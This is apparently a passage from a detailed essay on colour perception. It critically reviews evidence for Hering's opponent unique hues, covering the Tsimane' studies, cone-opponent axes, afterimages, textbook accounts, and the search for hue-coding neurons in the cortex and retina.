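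The study included 58 native Tsimane' speakers, of whom 27 spoke only Tsimane' and 31 also spoke Spanish, and 21 English speakers. The researchers covered a grid of coloured chips with a mask that left 30 positions visible, from red through orange, yellow and brown to green. Participants pointed to a green chip and a red chip, and then chose the chip that was least green and least red or, in other words, neither green nor red. The researcher then asked whether the chosen chip was red and whether it was green. Anyone who answered yes had to choose again. (The first ten Tsimane' speakers didn't get these follow-up questions, and the team excluded one of them for choosing the same chip as both the best green and neither red nor green.)

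English speakers mostly chose from a few chips that most English speakers would call yellow. Tsimane' speakers chose chips from a much wider part of the grid. The two distributions differed significantly (p = 0.002), and so did the amount of variation (p < 0.0001).

This result would mean little if the two groups had different ideas of red and green, so the researchers compared how they used the words in earlier tasks. On the Munsell hue scale, where red runs from 0 to 15 and green from 35 to 55, the averages were close:

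| | Tsimane' speakers | English speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Average hue of chips called red | 9.3 | 7.8 |
| Average hue of chips called green | 40.7 | 40.5 |
| Chose the most popular chip as the best red | 96% | 71% |
| Chose the most popular chip as the best green | 42% | 90% |

The chip most often chosen as the best red was the same in both groups, as was the chip most often chosen as the best green. However, Tsimane' speakers applied their word for red to a wider range of chips.

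The researchers also compared each person's final choice with the words they had used earlier. Nine of the 40 Tsimane' speakers in this comparison chose a chip they had previously called red or green, while none of the 21 English speakers did. When the researchers excluded those nine people, the difference between the groups was smaller but still significant (p = 0.013).

The Spanish speakers had a word for yellow, *amarillo*, but their choices did not differ significantly from those of people who spoke only Tsimane' (p = 0.49). Conway and colleagues suggest that having the word isn't enough, and that early education about primary colours may matter more. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because with a few dozen people spreading their choices over so many chips, a real difference could easily go undetected.

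A more serious problem is that "red" and "reddish" mean different things. Someone could reasonably choose an orange chip as neither red nor green in the everyday sense. But Hering's theory is about whether a colour has any trace of red in it, and orange does. The words "least red" suggest that stricter meaning, but the follow-up questions were only about whether the chip was red or green. The checks therefore show that both groups knew which colours the two words name, but not that they were judging the same thing in the final task.

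*Variation of Saturation Across Hue Affects Unique and Typical Hue Choices* compared two sets of samples that were most saturated at different hues. People's choices of unique red, yellow, green and blue all shifted towards the more saturated samples. Saturation also varies across the standard Munsell array, so English speakers may agree on yellow partly because the yellow chips are vivid. They also strongly preferred yellow to brown, although in Hering's theory either can be free of red and green. Conway and colleagues attribute this preference to the way children learn colours, but saturation could also contribute.

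Variation across a group also doesn't show how certain each person was. It could come from 58 people who each see a clear but different boundary, or from people who find several chips equally good. Having each person repeat the choice would help distinguish these possibilities.

Earlier work found a different result among Somali speakers, who chose yellows free of red and green much like those English speakers chose. Conway and colleagues object that the participants had been asked for a yellow, so the question already contained the answer. The objection is fair, but the Somali result still shows that a shared unique yellow isn't confined to English speakers. The Tsimane' study casts doubt on the idea that anyone who understands red and green will readily pick yellow as the colour between them, but it doesn't show that yellow looks different to the Tsimane'.

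### Are unique hues easier to find than mixed ones?

If unique yellow is a definite point and orange a vague region between red and yellow, people should set yellow more consistently than orange. Bosten and Lawrance-Owen tested this by having people set four mixed hues in the same way as the unique ones. For example, they asked for an orange that was neither too red nor too yellow.

These are the typical variations in one person's settings, calculated as the square roots of the average variances in the study:

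| Unique hue | Variation | Mixed hue | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 7.3° | Orange | 6.7° |
| Yellow | 8.0° | Blue-green | 12.0° |
| Red | 10.9° | Purple | 12.9° |
| Green | 11.9° | Yellow-green | 13.4° |

Settings for the unique hues varied less on average, but settings for orange varied least of all. Comparing the hues by angle is also unfair, because the same step in angle is easier to see in some parts of the colour plane than in others. The three hues with the least variation were orange, yellow and blue, which all lie near the line from blue to yellow.

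To allow for this, Bosten and Lawrance-Owen plotted the variation for all eight hues around the colour circle and fitted an ellipse. Blue, yellow, green and orange varied less than the ellipse predicted, while red did not. A second experiment with 58 people and a different scaling of the two axes gave much the same pattern. The correlation between people's settings in one session and their settings in another averaged 0.62 for unique hues and 0.61 for mixed ones.

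So unique hues, as a group, aren't located more precisely than other hues. This counts against the idea that the visual system represents them with special accuracy, but a colour can look unmixed without being easy to locate. Someone might be sure that a green is pure and still have trouble choosing between three neighbouring greens.

Hue scaling allows a similar comparison, because an experimenter can offer four other hues. According to Conway and colleagues, Bosten and Boehm (2014) found that people could rate the proportions of teal, purple, orange and lime in a colour as reliably as those of red, yellow, green and blue. On this scale, someone might rate a yellow as half orange and half lime.

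This result undermines the claim that Hering's four terms are necessary for describing hues consistently. It also shows that sufficiency is easy to achieve, because hues form a circle and any four well-spaced hues can serve as landmarks for the rest. Reliable ratings of yellow in terms of orange and lime don't show that yellow looks like a mixture of them to anyone, so Hering's claim about appearance could still be true. But for the same reason, reliable ratings of the red and yellow in orange don't prove that those hues are its elements.

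### What differences between people imply

Hering's pairs also predict how unique hues should differ between people. In the simplest model, all the colours that look neither red nor green lie on a straight line through grey, with yellow at one end and blue at the other. If one person's red–green mechanism gives more weight to S cones than another's, their line is rotated relative to the other person's, which shifts both unique yellow and unique blue. Someone whose unique yellow is further clockwise than average should then have a unique blue that is further clockwise too.

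*The Verriest Lecture* (Webster, 2020) reviews studies in which a person's choice of unique blue didn't predict their choice of unique yellow, and the same was true of red and green. The unique hues didn't predict the mixed ones either, so we can't predict where a person will put orange from their red and yellow. One person's best orange can be close to another's red or yellow. *Asymmetries in hue percepts and early cortical color coding* also cites several studies in which opposite ends of the opponent axes varied independently.

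The lack of correlation between yellow and blue is hard to explain with a single red–green mechanism, even if the line is curved. The two ends of a curved line don't have to be exactly opposite, which could weaken the connection between yellow and blue. But if one mechanism determines both ends, a change to it should usually still affect both.

Hue scaling gives more detail. Matera and colleagues found that ratings varied about twice as much between people as they did when one person repeated them, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the differences. They then used factor analysis to find groups of measurements that rise and fall together across people. If people differed mainly in two opponent mechanisms, the analysis should produce a few broad factors, each with opposite effects on opposite hues.

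The team instead found seven factors, each affecting only a narrow range of hues. Together they accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in the percentage task and 73 per cent in the compass task. None showed the pattern expected of an opponent pair, even though both tasks required people to describe every colour using Hering's hues. Webster reports seven or eight similar factors from an earlier study of 26 people.

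The exact number of factors is not very reliable, because there were 36 colours and only 28 people, and the count depends on a rule for deciding which factors are real. The researchers kept a factor if it had a substantial effect on at least four consecutive colours. When they analysed random data, this happened in about 4 per cent of cases. The absence of opposite effects on opposite hues is more important, because it agrees with the separate finding that people's unique blues and yellows are unrelated.

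Webster suggests that we may learn each colour category somewhat independently, from the pattern of activity it produces across many cells tuned to different hues. People could then differ in their idea of blue without differing in their idea of yellow. Some of the differences may also come from how people use colour words rather than from what they see. In another experiment Webster describes, people scaled the colours and also labelled them with one of eight names. Some factors affected both tasks, while others affected only the scaling or only the naming.

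## How cone-opponent cells came to be called red–green and blue–yellow

Physiologists first recorded opponent responses in the 1950s. They interpreted the responses using Hering's existing theory and named the cells after his hues. Later researchers plotted the cells' preferred colours and people's unique hues on the same diagram and found that only unique red lies close to a cone-opponent axis.

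### Two theories for two stages

In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz developed Thomas Young's proposal that colour vision depends on three kinds of receptor. This explained why mixtures of three lights can match almost any colour, but not why yellow looks unmixed. People see red and blue in purple, but nobody sees red and green in yellow, even though red and green light together can produce it. Hering began with observations like these and proposed three pairs of opposed processes in place of Helmholtz's three receptors.

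Hering wrote that his theory and the three-colour theory could exist side by side, in a passage quoted at the start of *The Categorisation of Non-Categorical Colours* (Cropper, Kvansakul and Little, 2013). He suggested using the three-colour theory for excitation and his own for sensation.

By the 1960s most researchers had adopted a compromise of this kind. The standard model, as Mollon and Jordan describe it, had a Helmholtz stage, the receptors, followed by a Hering stage. But the model placed the Hering stage in cells only a step or two beyond the receptors, far earlier in visual processing than anything Hering's observers could describe.

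### Opponent cells in fish and monkeys

In 1956 Gunnar Svaetichin reported slow voltage changes in fish retinas. In some recordings the voltage moved in opposite directions for short and long wavelengths. Svaetichin believed the signals came from single cones, but later work traced them to horizontal cells, which connect neighbouring receptors. Researchers sorted these responses into red/green and blue/yellow types.

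Two years later, Russell De Valois and colleagues found cells in the macaque LGN that some wavelengths excited and others inhibited. Wiesel and Hubel (1966) cite both discoveries and add that opponent responses had been found only in animals thought to have good colour vision. In cats, which are poor at telling colours apart, such cells were rare or absent. This was a good reason to link the cells to colour vision, but not to Hering's four hues in particular.

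De Valois, Israel Abramov and Gerald Jacobs published the most influential set of recordings in 1966. They sorted the opponent cells of the macaque LGN into four groups, labelled +R−G, +G−R, +Y−B and +B−Y. A +G−R cell, for example, fired faster in green light and slower in red light. Other cells fired faster at every wavelength or slower at every wavelength, and seemed to carry the light–dark signal.

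Researchers could have labelled the cells by wavelength or by their cone inputs. Naming them red–green and blue–yellow added an interpretation to the recordings.

A later statistical analysis of 147 of these cells gave better evidence for the number of dimensions in their responses than for the choice of red–green and yellow–blue as the axes. Three components accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the responses. Rotating the first two produced curves that matched the average red–green and yellow–blue cells, but any other rotation of those two would have accounted for just as much of the variation.

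### A theory of colour words

The labels soon mattered outside physiology. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay had argued that the basic colour words of all languages name categories from a small shared set. They found that the best examples of these words were similar colours across languages, and that languages seemed to acquire the words in a constrained order.

Kay and Chad McDaniel proposed a biological explanation in 1978. They treated the meaning of each colour word as a fuzzy set, to which a colour can belong to any degree between 0 and 1. A crimson might belong fully to "red", and an orange only partly. For red, yellow, green and blue, they took the degrees of membership from the responses of De Valois's opponent cells.

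Kay and McDaniel derived other colour words by combining these sets. "Orange" covers the colours that belong to both the red and yellow sets, and best fits those that belong equally to both. Some languages have one word for green and blue, which they treated as the union of those two sets. They also suggested that the earliest colour vocabularies divide warm colours from cool ones.

If everyone has the same cells, and the cells determine the basic colour categories, then languages should agree on where those categories lie. The weakest assumption in this argument is that the response of a +R−G cell equals the degree to which a colour is red. If the cell computes L−M, we have no reason to expect a word for red to follow its response.

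In *Where in the World Color Survey is the support for the Hering Primaries*, Kimberly Jameson writes that the work of Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson (a different researcher) was the main reason people long accepted Hering's model as a description of both the LGN and the appearance of colours. Opinion about the LGN began to change only in the 1980s, after experiments by Krauskopf, Derrington, Lennie and their colleagues.

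### Why the names seemed right

Calling the cells red–green and blue–yellow was a reasonable guess. Hering's theory requires two mechanisms for hue and one for lightness, and the recordings showed two kinds of opponent cell and one non-opponent kind.

The opposite signs also seemed to explain why nobody sees a reddish green. A cell cannot fire above and below its resting rate at the same moment, so it could not signal red and green together if one direction meant red and the other green. The same reasoning applies to any pair of qualities assigned to the two directions, so it doesn't show that the pair is red and green.

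The cells' responses also roughly matched their names. On Hurvich and Jameson's account, the red–green response is negative only between unique blue, at about 475 nanometres, and unique yellow, at about 575. An L−M cell whose response is zero at unique yellow has a negative response at all shorter wavelengths and a positive one at all longer wavelengths. Over a spectrum from 400 to 700 nanometres, the two responses therefore have the same sign for about 225 of the 300 nanometres.

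Violet light looks reddish, although the L−M response to it is negative. The 1966 recordings already showed this discrepancy. Malkoc, Kay and Webster (2005), in *Variations in normal color vision. IV. Binary hues and hue scaling*, cite those recordings as evidence that LGN cells lack the second "red" response at short wavelengths that a red–green mechanism should have.

Experiments with single wavelengths also gave a misleading picture of yellow. S cones barely respond to light of 570 to 580 nanometres, so researchers looked for an explanation of unique yellow in the balance between L and M cones alone. But Webster, Miyahara and colleagues (2000) point out in *Variations in normal color vision. II. Unique hues* that for paler colours, such as those on a screen or a painted surface, unique yellow depends on the signals of all three cone types.

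Asking people about the axes directly may not reveal the problem either. Cropper and colleagues describe experiments in which observers were asked to say how red or green colours on one of the cone-opponent axes looked, and could do so even though the colours were poor examples of red and green. Observers who can answer only "red" or "green" will call a bluish green "green".

### Where the unique hues fall

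Krauskopf, Williams and Heeley identified the cardinal directions in 1982. According to Cropper and colleagues, the three remarked at the time that the ends of the axes did not line up with the unique hues.

Webster and colleagues measured the gap in 51 people. A coloured square appeared on a grey background for about a quarter of a second, and the observer chose between two answers, such as "too red" or "too green" when the target was unique yellow. The program adjusted the hue angle until both answers were equally likely. All the colours were equally luminous and equally far from grey.

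Malkoc and colleagues later tested 73 students in a similar way, and included four mixed hues. (One of the authors was Paul Kay, who had helped to build the theory of colour words on the LGN cells.) Both studies scaled the axes by detection thresholds, with the L end of the L−M axis at 0 degrees and the S end of the S−(L+M) axis at 90, so their averages are directly comparable:

| Hue | Webster and colleagues, 51 people | Malkoc and colleagues, 73 people | Distance from nearest end of an axis (73 people) |
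|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.4° | 358.8° | 1.2° |
| Purple | – | 78.7° | 11.3° |
| Blue | 144.6° | 140.4° | 39.6° |
| Blue-green | – | 169.6° | 10.4° |
| Green | 205.1° | 209.7° | 29.7° |
| Yellow-green | – | 265.3° | 4.7° |
| Yellow | 309.7° | 308.0° | 38.0° |
| Orange | – | 329.6° | 30.4° |

Unique red is almost exactly on the L−M axis. Unique blue and unique yellow are each nearly 45 degrees from the nearest axis, which is the farthest any hue can be.

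Individuals also differ widely from these averages. In the group of 51, unique red ranged over about 20 degrees, unique yellow over about 40 and unique green over nearly 70. Differences in people's cones should move the L−M axis by only about 2 degrees, so even unique red matches the axis only on average.

The cosine rule from the LGN recordings turns these angles into responses. For colours equally far from grey, the response of an L−M mechanism is proportional to the cosine of the hue angle, and that of an S−(L+M) mechanism to the sine. With the averages for the 51 people, as percentages of each mechanism's strongest response, this gives:

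| Unique hue | L−M | S−(L+M) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | +100% | +1% |
| Yellow | +64% | −77% |
| Green | −91% | −42% |
| Blue | −82% | +58% |

A red–green mechanism should give zero for yellow and blue, but L−M gives a strong "red" response to yellow and a "green" response to blue that is nearly as large as its response to green. A blue–yellow mechanism should give zero for red and green. S−(L+M) does so for red, but its response to green is well over half as large as its response to yellow.

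Mollon and Jordan show the same mismatch on the MacLeod–Boynton diagram, where colours with the same ratio of L to M signals lie on the same vertical line. If L−M were the red–green mechanism, unique yellow, white and unique blue would all lie on one vertical line. But the line from unique yellow, at about 572 nanometres, to unique blue, at about 475 nanometres, is clearly slanted.

Mollon and Jordan tested a possible objection, that the visual system compares L and M with whatever currently looks white and the researchers had assumed the wrong white. They had 19 observers set unique yellow in a small patch surrounded by a white ring, using three different whites. On the L−M account, unique yellow should always have had the same L-to-M ratio as the surrounding white. Instead, in each case, a line drawn from the yellow through the white passed much closer to unique blue than this account predicts.

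### Can a better choice of axes remove the mismatch?

The sizes of the angles depend on how one scales the axes, so perhaps each person's unique hues match fixed proportions of that person's own cone-opponent signals. This idea has some support within a single observer. Webster and colleagues note that when adaptation reduces someone's sensitivity to L−M, a yellow that previously looked pure appears greenish, as expected if the proportion is fixed.

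The idea does not explain differences between people. The researchers compared six observers' unique hues with their relative sensitivity to the two axes and found no clear relationship. Sensitivity varied about twofold, while the settings for yellow and green implied a fourfold variation.

The team also calculated that if 49 people with different cone sensitivities all used the same proportions, their unique yellows and blues would have a correlation of 0.99. The measured correlation in the 51 observers was −0.24, not statistically significant. Careless settings can't account for this, because the correlation between sessions on different days was 0.88 for both yellow and blue.

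*Unique yellow shifts for small and brief stimuli in the central retina* notes that people with normal colour vision can have from 0.4 to 13 L cones for every M cone, with no meaningful effect on the wavelength they choose as unique yellow in a large patch.

Rotating the axes doesn't align them with the unique hues either, because the opposite hues don't lie on straight lines through grey. The colour opposite the average unique red is at 180.4 degrees, while the average unique green is at 205.1, almost 25 degrees away. The average unique blue is about 15 degrees from the point opposite yellow. When Webster and colleagues examined each of six people, the line from red through grey to green was bent in all six. The line from yellow to blue was bent in some but looked straight in others.

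This result doesn't depend on how the axes are scaled, because stretching an axis changes the angles but can't straighten a bent line. It also rules out any weighted sum of the two coordinates as the blue–yellow mechanism. The null of such a sum is a straight line through grey. A blue–yellow mechanism should have both unique red and unique green in its null, and no straight line through grey passes through both. Rotating the S−(L+M) axis would therefore correct its response to one of them but worsen its response to the other.

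The bend also affects how lights mix. With the average hues for the 51 people, equal amounts of unique red and unique green give a colour at about 283 degrees, between yellow-green and yellow. No colour looks both reddish and greenish, but lights of unique red and unique green don't cancel to grey. Cancelling a unique red requires a bluish green.

### Axes as boundaries between colours

The mixed hues in Malkoc and colleagues' study lie closer to the axes than most of the unique hues. Blue-green, yellow-green and purple are within about 11 degrees of an end of an axis. People agreed most closely about blue-green, whose settings ranged over 27 degrees, compared with 59 for blue and 44 for green.

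This suggests that, away from red, the axes may mark boundaries between colour categories rather than their centres. At the M end of the L−M axis, a little more S-cone signal makes a colour look bluer and a little less makes it look greener. At the low-S end of the S−(L+M) axis, a higher ratio of L to M makes a colour look yellower and a lower ratio makes it look greener. The sign of S−(L+M) would then help to separate blue from green, and the sign of L−M to separate yellow from green.

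Another 59 students gave similar results when they scaled the hues of 24 colours. On average, they described the colour at the M end as a nearly equal mixture of blue and green, and the colour at the low-S end as a balanced mixture of green and yellow.

Malkoc and colleagues call the connection weak because people differ so much, and purple fits less well than the others. Hering's theory also gives no reason for boundaries to fall on these axes, since his mechanisms should respond most strongly to unmixed colours. Still, the study shows that the axes have some bearing on colour appearance. Accurate names for their ends would be "red", "blue-green", "purple" and "yellow-green", which do not form Hering's pairs.

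### Does "warm versus cool" fit an axis better?

The L−M axis runs from red to a bluish green, so "warm–cool" might seem a more natural name for it. Manalansan, Whitehead and Webster (2025), in *Warm versus cool colors and their relation to color perception*, tested whether that name fits. Observers rated 36 hues at three luminance levels on a seven-point scale from very cool to very warm. They also set the four unique hues and four mixed ones.

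Of 25 observers, 19 gave ratings that changed systematically between one warm region and one cool region, and the researchers analysed only those 19. The other six either barely distinguished warm from cool or used the words differently.

Angles from this study aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because its scaling makes S−(L+M) about 1.9 times as long relative to L−M. Converting the averages for the 51 people to the new scale moves yellow from 310 to 294 degrees and green from 205 to 222. The new study measured yellow at 293 and green at 220, so most of the apparent change in those two hues comes from the scaling. The match is poorer for blue, which converts to 127 degrees but was measured at 140, and for red, which converts to 1 but was measured at 350.

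At the middle luminance, the colours rated warmest averaged 342 degrees, 18 degrees from one end of the L−M axis, and the coolest averaged 147 degrees, 33 degrees from the other end. In the same observers, unique red and unique green were 10 and 40 degrees from those ends, so "warm–cool" fits the ends about as badly as "red–green".

"Warm–cool" fits the L−M axis slightly better than "red–green" does at the null, the two directions (90 and 270 degrees) where colours give no L−M response. Colours there should look neither warm nor cool. The measured boundaries between warm and cool were at 58 and 249 degrees, about 32 and 21 degrees from the null. Unique blue and unique yellow, which should lie at the null of a red–green axis, were 50 and 23 degrees from it.

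The warm–cool settings differed from the axes by a statistically significant amount, except at one boundary at the highest luminance. "Warm–cool" is therefore a somewhat better name for the null of L−M, but still inaccurate. Warm–cool also does not behave like a single opponent dimension, because people who placed the warmest colour further round the circle than average did not reliably place the coolest colour further round too.

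Warm and cool were more closely related to saturation. Colours at the same distance from grey in the cone-opponent plane don't all look equally saturated, or vivid. The researchers estimated saturation using CIELAB, a standard colour space in which distances are meant to match the differences people see. The warmest and coolest colours were close to the least saturated ones, and the boundaries between warm and cool were close to the most saturated.

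Manalansan and colleagues suggest that vision may have adapted to the range of warm and cool colours in people's surroundings, which would make differences in that direction look weaker, but they didn't test this. CIELAB also only approximates how vivid colours look, and they didn't ask these observers to judge saturation.

### What afterimages follow

Afterimages are perhaps the best-known demonstration of Hering's pairs. The usual explanation is that if you stare at a green shape and then look at white paper, you see red because the green half of a red–green mechanism has tired. Witzel (2025), in *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages*, checked which colours people actually see.

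Adaptation in Hering's mechanisms should give red a green afterimage and yellow a blue one. Adaptation in the cone-opponent cells should instead shift grey away from the original colour, in proportion to that colour, so that the afterimage lies exactly 180 degrees from it in the cone-opponent plane.

Adaptation in the cones themselves works by division. Each cone type becomes less sensitive in proportion to how strongly the original colour stimulated it. When the eye returns to grey, its signal is:

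afterimage signal = (response to grey − response to the original colour) / response to the original colour

The pinkish-purple patch from the earlier worked example shows the difference. Its L, M and S values are 666.8, 333.2 and 23.25, and the grey's are 656.8, 343.2 and 18.25. If adaptation is complete, the formula gives −1.5 per cent for L, +3.0 per cent for M and −21.5 per cent for S. The patch itself produced an L−M signal of 4.4 per cent and an S−(L+M) signal of 27.4 per cent. In the afterimage, these signals are −4.5 and −21.5 per cent.

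The S−(L+M) signal has shrunk but the L−M signal hasn't, so the afterimage's hue is no longer exactly opposite the patch's. With the threshold scaling, the patch is at 37 degrees and its opposite is at 217, but the cone formula predicts an afterimage at 210.

If the patch had reduced the S response by 5 instead of raising it, the S signal in the afterimage would have been 5 / 13.25, or 38 per cent. Cone adaptation therefore predicts stronger afterimages from colours that stimulate S cones weakly, while cone-opponent adaptation predicts the same strength whether the S response rises or falls.

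In Witzel's first experiment, 31 people stared at each of eight strong colours for 20 seconds. The colour then gave way to a grey disc surrounded by nine coloured segments, and they clicked on the segment closest to the afterimage. Witzel used a separate naming task to find out what people called these colours:

| Colour stared at | Hering's opposite | Name of the afterimage colour |
|---|---|---|
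| Red | Green | Blue |
| Yellow | Blue | Purple |
| Green | Red | Pink or purple |
| Blue | Yellow | Brown or orange |

On average, predictions from Hering's pairs missed the measured hue by 34 degrees more than predictions from cone adaptation did. In a second version with 52 people and 24 less saturated colours, the difference was 26 degrees. Differences this large make Hering's pairs a poor explanation of afterimages.

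The case against the cone-opponent cells rests on smaller differences. Predictions based on these cells were worse than those based on the cones by about 5 degrees in the first version and only half a degree in the second. However, the two explanations predict different patterns of error. Cone adaptation should shift afterimages away from the exact opposites and towards three regions of the hue circle, one for each cone type. The measured shifts correlated with the predicted ones at 0.98 for the eight colours and 0.81 for the 24.

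A further experiment measured the strength of afterimages as well as their hue. Ten people fixed their eyes on the centre of a coloured ring while a grey spot moved around it. The spot took on the colour of the afterimage, and the participants adjusted a central disc to match. The group's average strengths for 72 colours correlated at 0.90 with the predictions from cone adaptation. The predictions from the cone-opponent cells were particularly poor here.

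Witzel concludes that adaptation in the cones fully explains the colours of afterimages. The pattern across experiments supports this, but the model is a formula for how sensitivity changes and doesn't identify the process in the cell. It also uses the cone sensitivities of a standard observer, and its fit varied considerably between individuals. Other researchers had recorded a rebound signal in retinal ganglion cells after a colour disappeared. Witzel interprets this as the cells passing on and prolonging a change that began in the cones.

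The afterimage experiments remove a popular argument for Hering's pairs, but they do not contradict his observation that no colour looks reddish and greenish at once, which led him to propose the pairs. That observation concerns how a colour looks at one moment, whereas an afterimage depends on what the eye saw before.

### The old names in current textbooks

In 1997 Mollon and Jordan observed that most colour scientists had stopped equating early opponent cells with Hering's processes, but that psychology textbooks still did so. Some still do. For example, the 2024 Macmillan Learning edition of the Myers textbook for Advanced Placement psychology, a course taken by American high-school students, states that researchers "confirmed Hering's hypothesis" a century after he proposed it. It describes neurons in the retina and thalamus, the part of the brain that contains the LGN, as turned on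 by red and off by green, or the reverse.

It would be correct to say that some neurons in the retina and LGN increase their firing for some wavelengths and decrease it for others. But the textbook's description gives students no reason to expect L−M's strong "green" response to unique blue.

The same page presents afterimages as evidence, with the claim that green will turn into red and yellow into blue, and a flag in black, green and yellow for students to try. A student who expects the red of the American flag may well accept a pink as close enough. Witzel names other recent textbooks that explain afterimages by colour opponency.

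Researchers have also kept the vocabulary, though often with a different meaning. Webster and colleagues note that their field often loosely calls the two axes red–green and blue–yellow. In work on colour words, Kimberly Jameson quotes Kay in 2005 as still basing a theory on opponent red/green and yellow/blue "phenomenal channels". "Phenomenal" refers to how colours appear, so measurements of LGN cells alone could not refute this version of the theory. But it lacks the support that the 1978 version drew from recordings of known cells.

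Beside its account of Hering, the Myers textbook has a margin note to students that theories evolve and that some of those in the book may change.

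## The search for neurons that match the unique hues

Although L−M isn't Hering's red–green process, that process might arise later in the visual system, once the brain has recombined the two cone-opponent signals. Russell De Valois, whose laboratory had named the LGN cells after Hering's hues in 1966, later adopted this view.

### Adding S-cone signals in the cortex

*A multi-stage color model* (De Valois and De Valois, 1993) divides colour processing into three stages. The first is the cones, with ten L cones and five M cones for every S cone. At the second stage, the retina compares the cones' signals, which gives the parvocellular cells of the LGN effectively a single colour axis, L against M. At the third stage, the cortex adds the S-opponent signal to that axis in some cells and subtracts it in others, which turns one axis into two. *Standard model of color vision* (De Valois, 1994)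 states that the S-opponent cells are not the yellow–blue system. In the model, they modify the L−M signal.

The table shows how much this helps, using the average unique hues of Webster and colleagues' 51 observers. It gives the mechanism's response to each hue as a percentage of its strongest response. S' is the S−(L+M) signal, and both signals have equal weight for simplicity.

| Unique hue | L−M alone | (L−M) + S' | (L−M) − S' |
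|---|---|---|---|
| Red | +100% | +71% | +70% |
| Yellow | +64% | −9% | +100% |
| Green | −91% | −94% | −34% |
| Blue | −82% | −17% | −99% |

The sum is a much better red–green mechanism than L−M, because its responses to yellow and blue are fairly close to zero. A strong S signal can also make the sum positive for violet light, which would explain why violet looks reddish.

The difference works less well as a yellow–blue mechanism. It responds most strongly to yellow and blue, but red also produces a strong "yellow" response. Changing the weights can't make the response zero for both red and green, because the line joining them through grey is bent. A complete model therefore needs more than addition and subtraction.

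The improvement is also weak evidence that the brain does this sum, since anyone who knows where the unique hues lie can choose weights that fit them. Patterson, Neitz and Neitz (2019), in *Reconciling Color Vision Models With Midget Ganglion Cell Receptive Fields*, call the added S-cone input an ad hoc solution. They also point out that the model specified a calculation but not the cells that perform it, and that there was no direct evidence at the time of a circuit that combined the two signals.

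### Mixing in the primary visual cortex

L−M and S-opponent signals from the LGN arrive in different layers of the primary visual cortex (V1), so V1 is a natural place to look for such a circuit. In *Cone opponent functional domains in primary visual cortex combine signals*, Li, Garg and colleagues (2022) showed anaesthetised macaques patterns that changed the signal of only one cone type at a time, and mapped which patches of V1 responded. In three of the animals, they also followed single neurons using a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active. They recorded 13,117 neurons that responded to visual patterns, and could map the receptive fields of 2,420.

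Neurons that responded to an increase in the L signal clustered with those that responded to a decrease in the M signal. Neighbouring patches had the opposite preference. Patches that responded to increases in the S signal also sat next to patches that responded to decreases. Where the L/M patches overlapped with the S patches, neurons preferred colours that mixed both signals, and in places the preferred hue changed steadily around a central point in a pinwheel pattern.

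This is good evidence that V1 combines the cone-opponent signals in an orderly way. Li and colleagues go further and equate the four kinds of overlap with the mechanisms for red, green, yellow and blue. But two signals that can each go up or down have only four combinations, and all four occur. The overlaps would look the same if V1 encoded every hue and gave none special status.

The match to red is also poor. Li and colleagues assign red to the overlap of "more L" and "more S". An equal mixture of those signals lies at 45 degrees on the threshold scaling, roughly midway between unique red (near 0 degrees) and purple (near 79 degrees). The other three mixtures come within about 20 degrees of their unique hues.

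Tellez, Bartolo and colleagues (*Neural mechanisms of color encoding in macaque V1*, 2026) recorded from neurons in awake macaques, in the part of V1 that serves the centre of gaze. They flashed discs that differed in hue but not in saturation or luminance. Of 595 neurons, 110 were tuned to colour, and nearly all of those preferred a single hue. The preferred hues were concentrated along a line from blue to orange and in the green part of the hue circle. This pattern doesn't match four clusters at the unique hues, or two clusters at the ends of one of Hering's pairs, because Hering paired blue with yellow, not orange.

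Weighted sums of the cone signals explained an average of 61 per cent of the variation in these cells' responses to the discs. Much of the tuning in V1 is therefore linear in the cone signals, and the rest requires nonlinear steps.

### Could rare cells in the retina carry hue?

Maureen and Jay Neitz's laboratory at the University of Washington proposes instead that the mixing happens in the retina, in a small group of midget cells, and that the ordinary L−M cells have nothing to do with hue.

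Patterson and colleagues begin with the ordinary midget cell, which near the centre of gaze compares one cone with its neighbours and so responds to black–white edges as well as red–green ones. This makes it close to ideal for seeing fine detail but poor for signalling hue. The cell also doesn't respond to S cones, so it can't distinguish a red surface, which reflects only long wavelengths, from a violet one, which reflects short wavelengths as well.

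The genetic history of the cones gives another reason to doubt that L−M cells evolved for hue. The midget circuit is older than the separate L and M cones of primates with full three-cone vision. In an animal with S cones and only one kind of longer-wavelength cone, most midget cells compare a cone with others of its own type and can therefore signal only edges. When a change in the pigment genes split that cone type in two, the same wiring would have started to subtract M from L without any new purpose. If a few midget cells already received S-cone input, the split would have given them exactly the combinations that colour appearance seems to require:

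- M against L+S, for green and red
- L against M+S, for yellow and blue

These cells could be rare. People see the colours of surfaces less sharply than their edges, and Patterson and colleagues estimate that hue cells making up 5 to 10 per cent of the ganglion cells at the centre of gaze would be enough. They propose that the S signal reaches the hue cells through HII horizontal cells.

*How We See Black and White*, from the same research programme, explains that the original version of the proposal required a separate type of ganglion cell, recognisable by its shape. Anatomists found no such type, so the theory now relies on a subset of midget cells that differ in their S-cone input.

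For decades, researchers disagreed about whether these cells existed. Surveys of the retina and LGN in the 1970s and 1980s reported some, as did later ones, but one large study of midget cells concluded that S-cone input was unlikely. Patterson and colleagues object that this study also missed another kind of midget cell with S-cone input, for which there is now good evidence. A stimulus that fills the whole field may hide S signals by driving a cell's centre and surround at once.

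Direct imaging has now largely confirmed that these cells exist. In *Cone-Opponent Ganglion Cells in the Primate Fovea Tuned to Non-Cardinal Color Directions*, Godat, Kohout and colleagues used optics that correct for the eye's blur to watch ganglion cells respond in living macaques. They found both kinds, M against L+S and L against M+S. The team included Sara Patterson, who argued for such cells in 2019, and David Williams, who helped identify the cardinal directions in 1982.

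Godat and colleagues caution that the match between these cells' cone inputs and the four hues is only a correlation. A cell that subtracts M and S from L may help people see yellow, or it may do something else. Patterson and colleagues themselves list ganglion cells that compare wavelengths to control the pupil or set the body clock and have no effect on hue.

Stimulating single cones gives more direct evidence about perception, but the results are mixed. Patterson and colleagues cite experiments in which most L and M cones produced a white sensation and only a few produced a coloured one, as expected if few cells carry hue. If ordinary midget cells were responsible, those with a stronger L−M difference should have given a stronger colour, but the types of the surrounding cones made no difference. However, *Spatial summation of individual cones in human color vision* reports that stimulating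 two cones together generally produced a colour close to the average of what each produced alone. This suggests that every cone contributes something to hue, which is difficult to reconcile with only a small group of cells carrying it.

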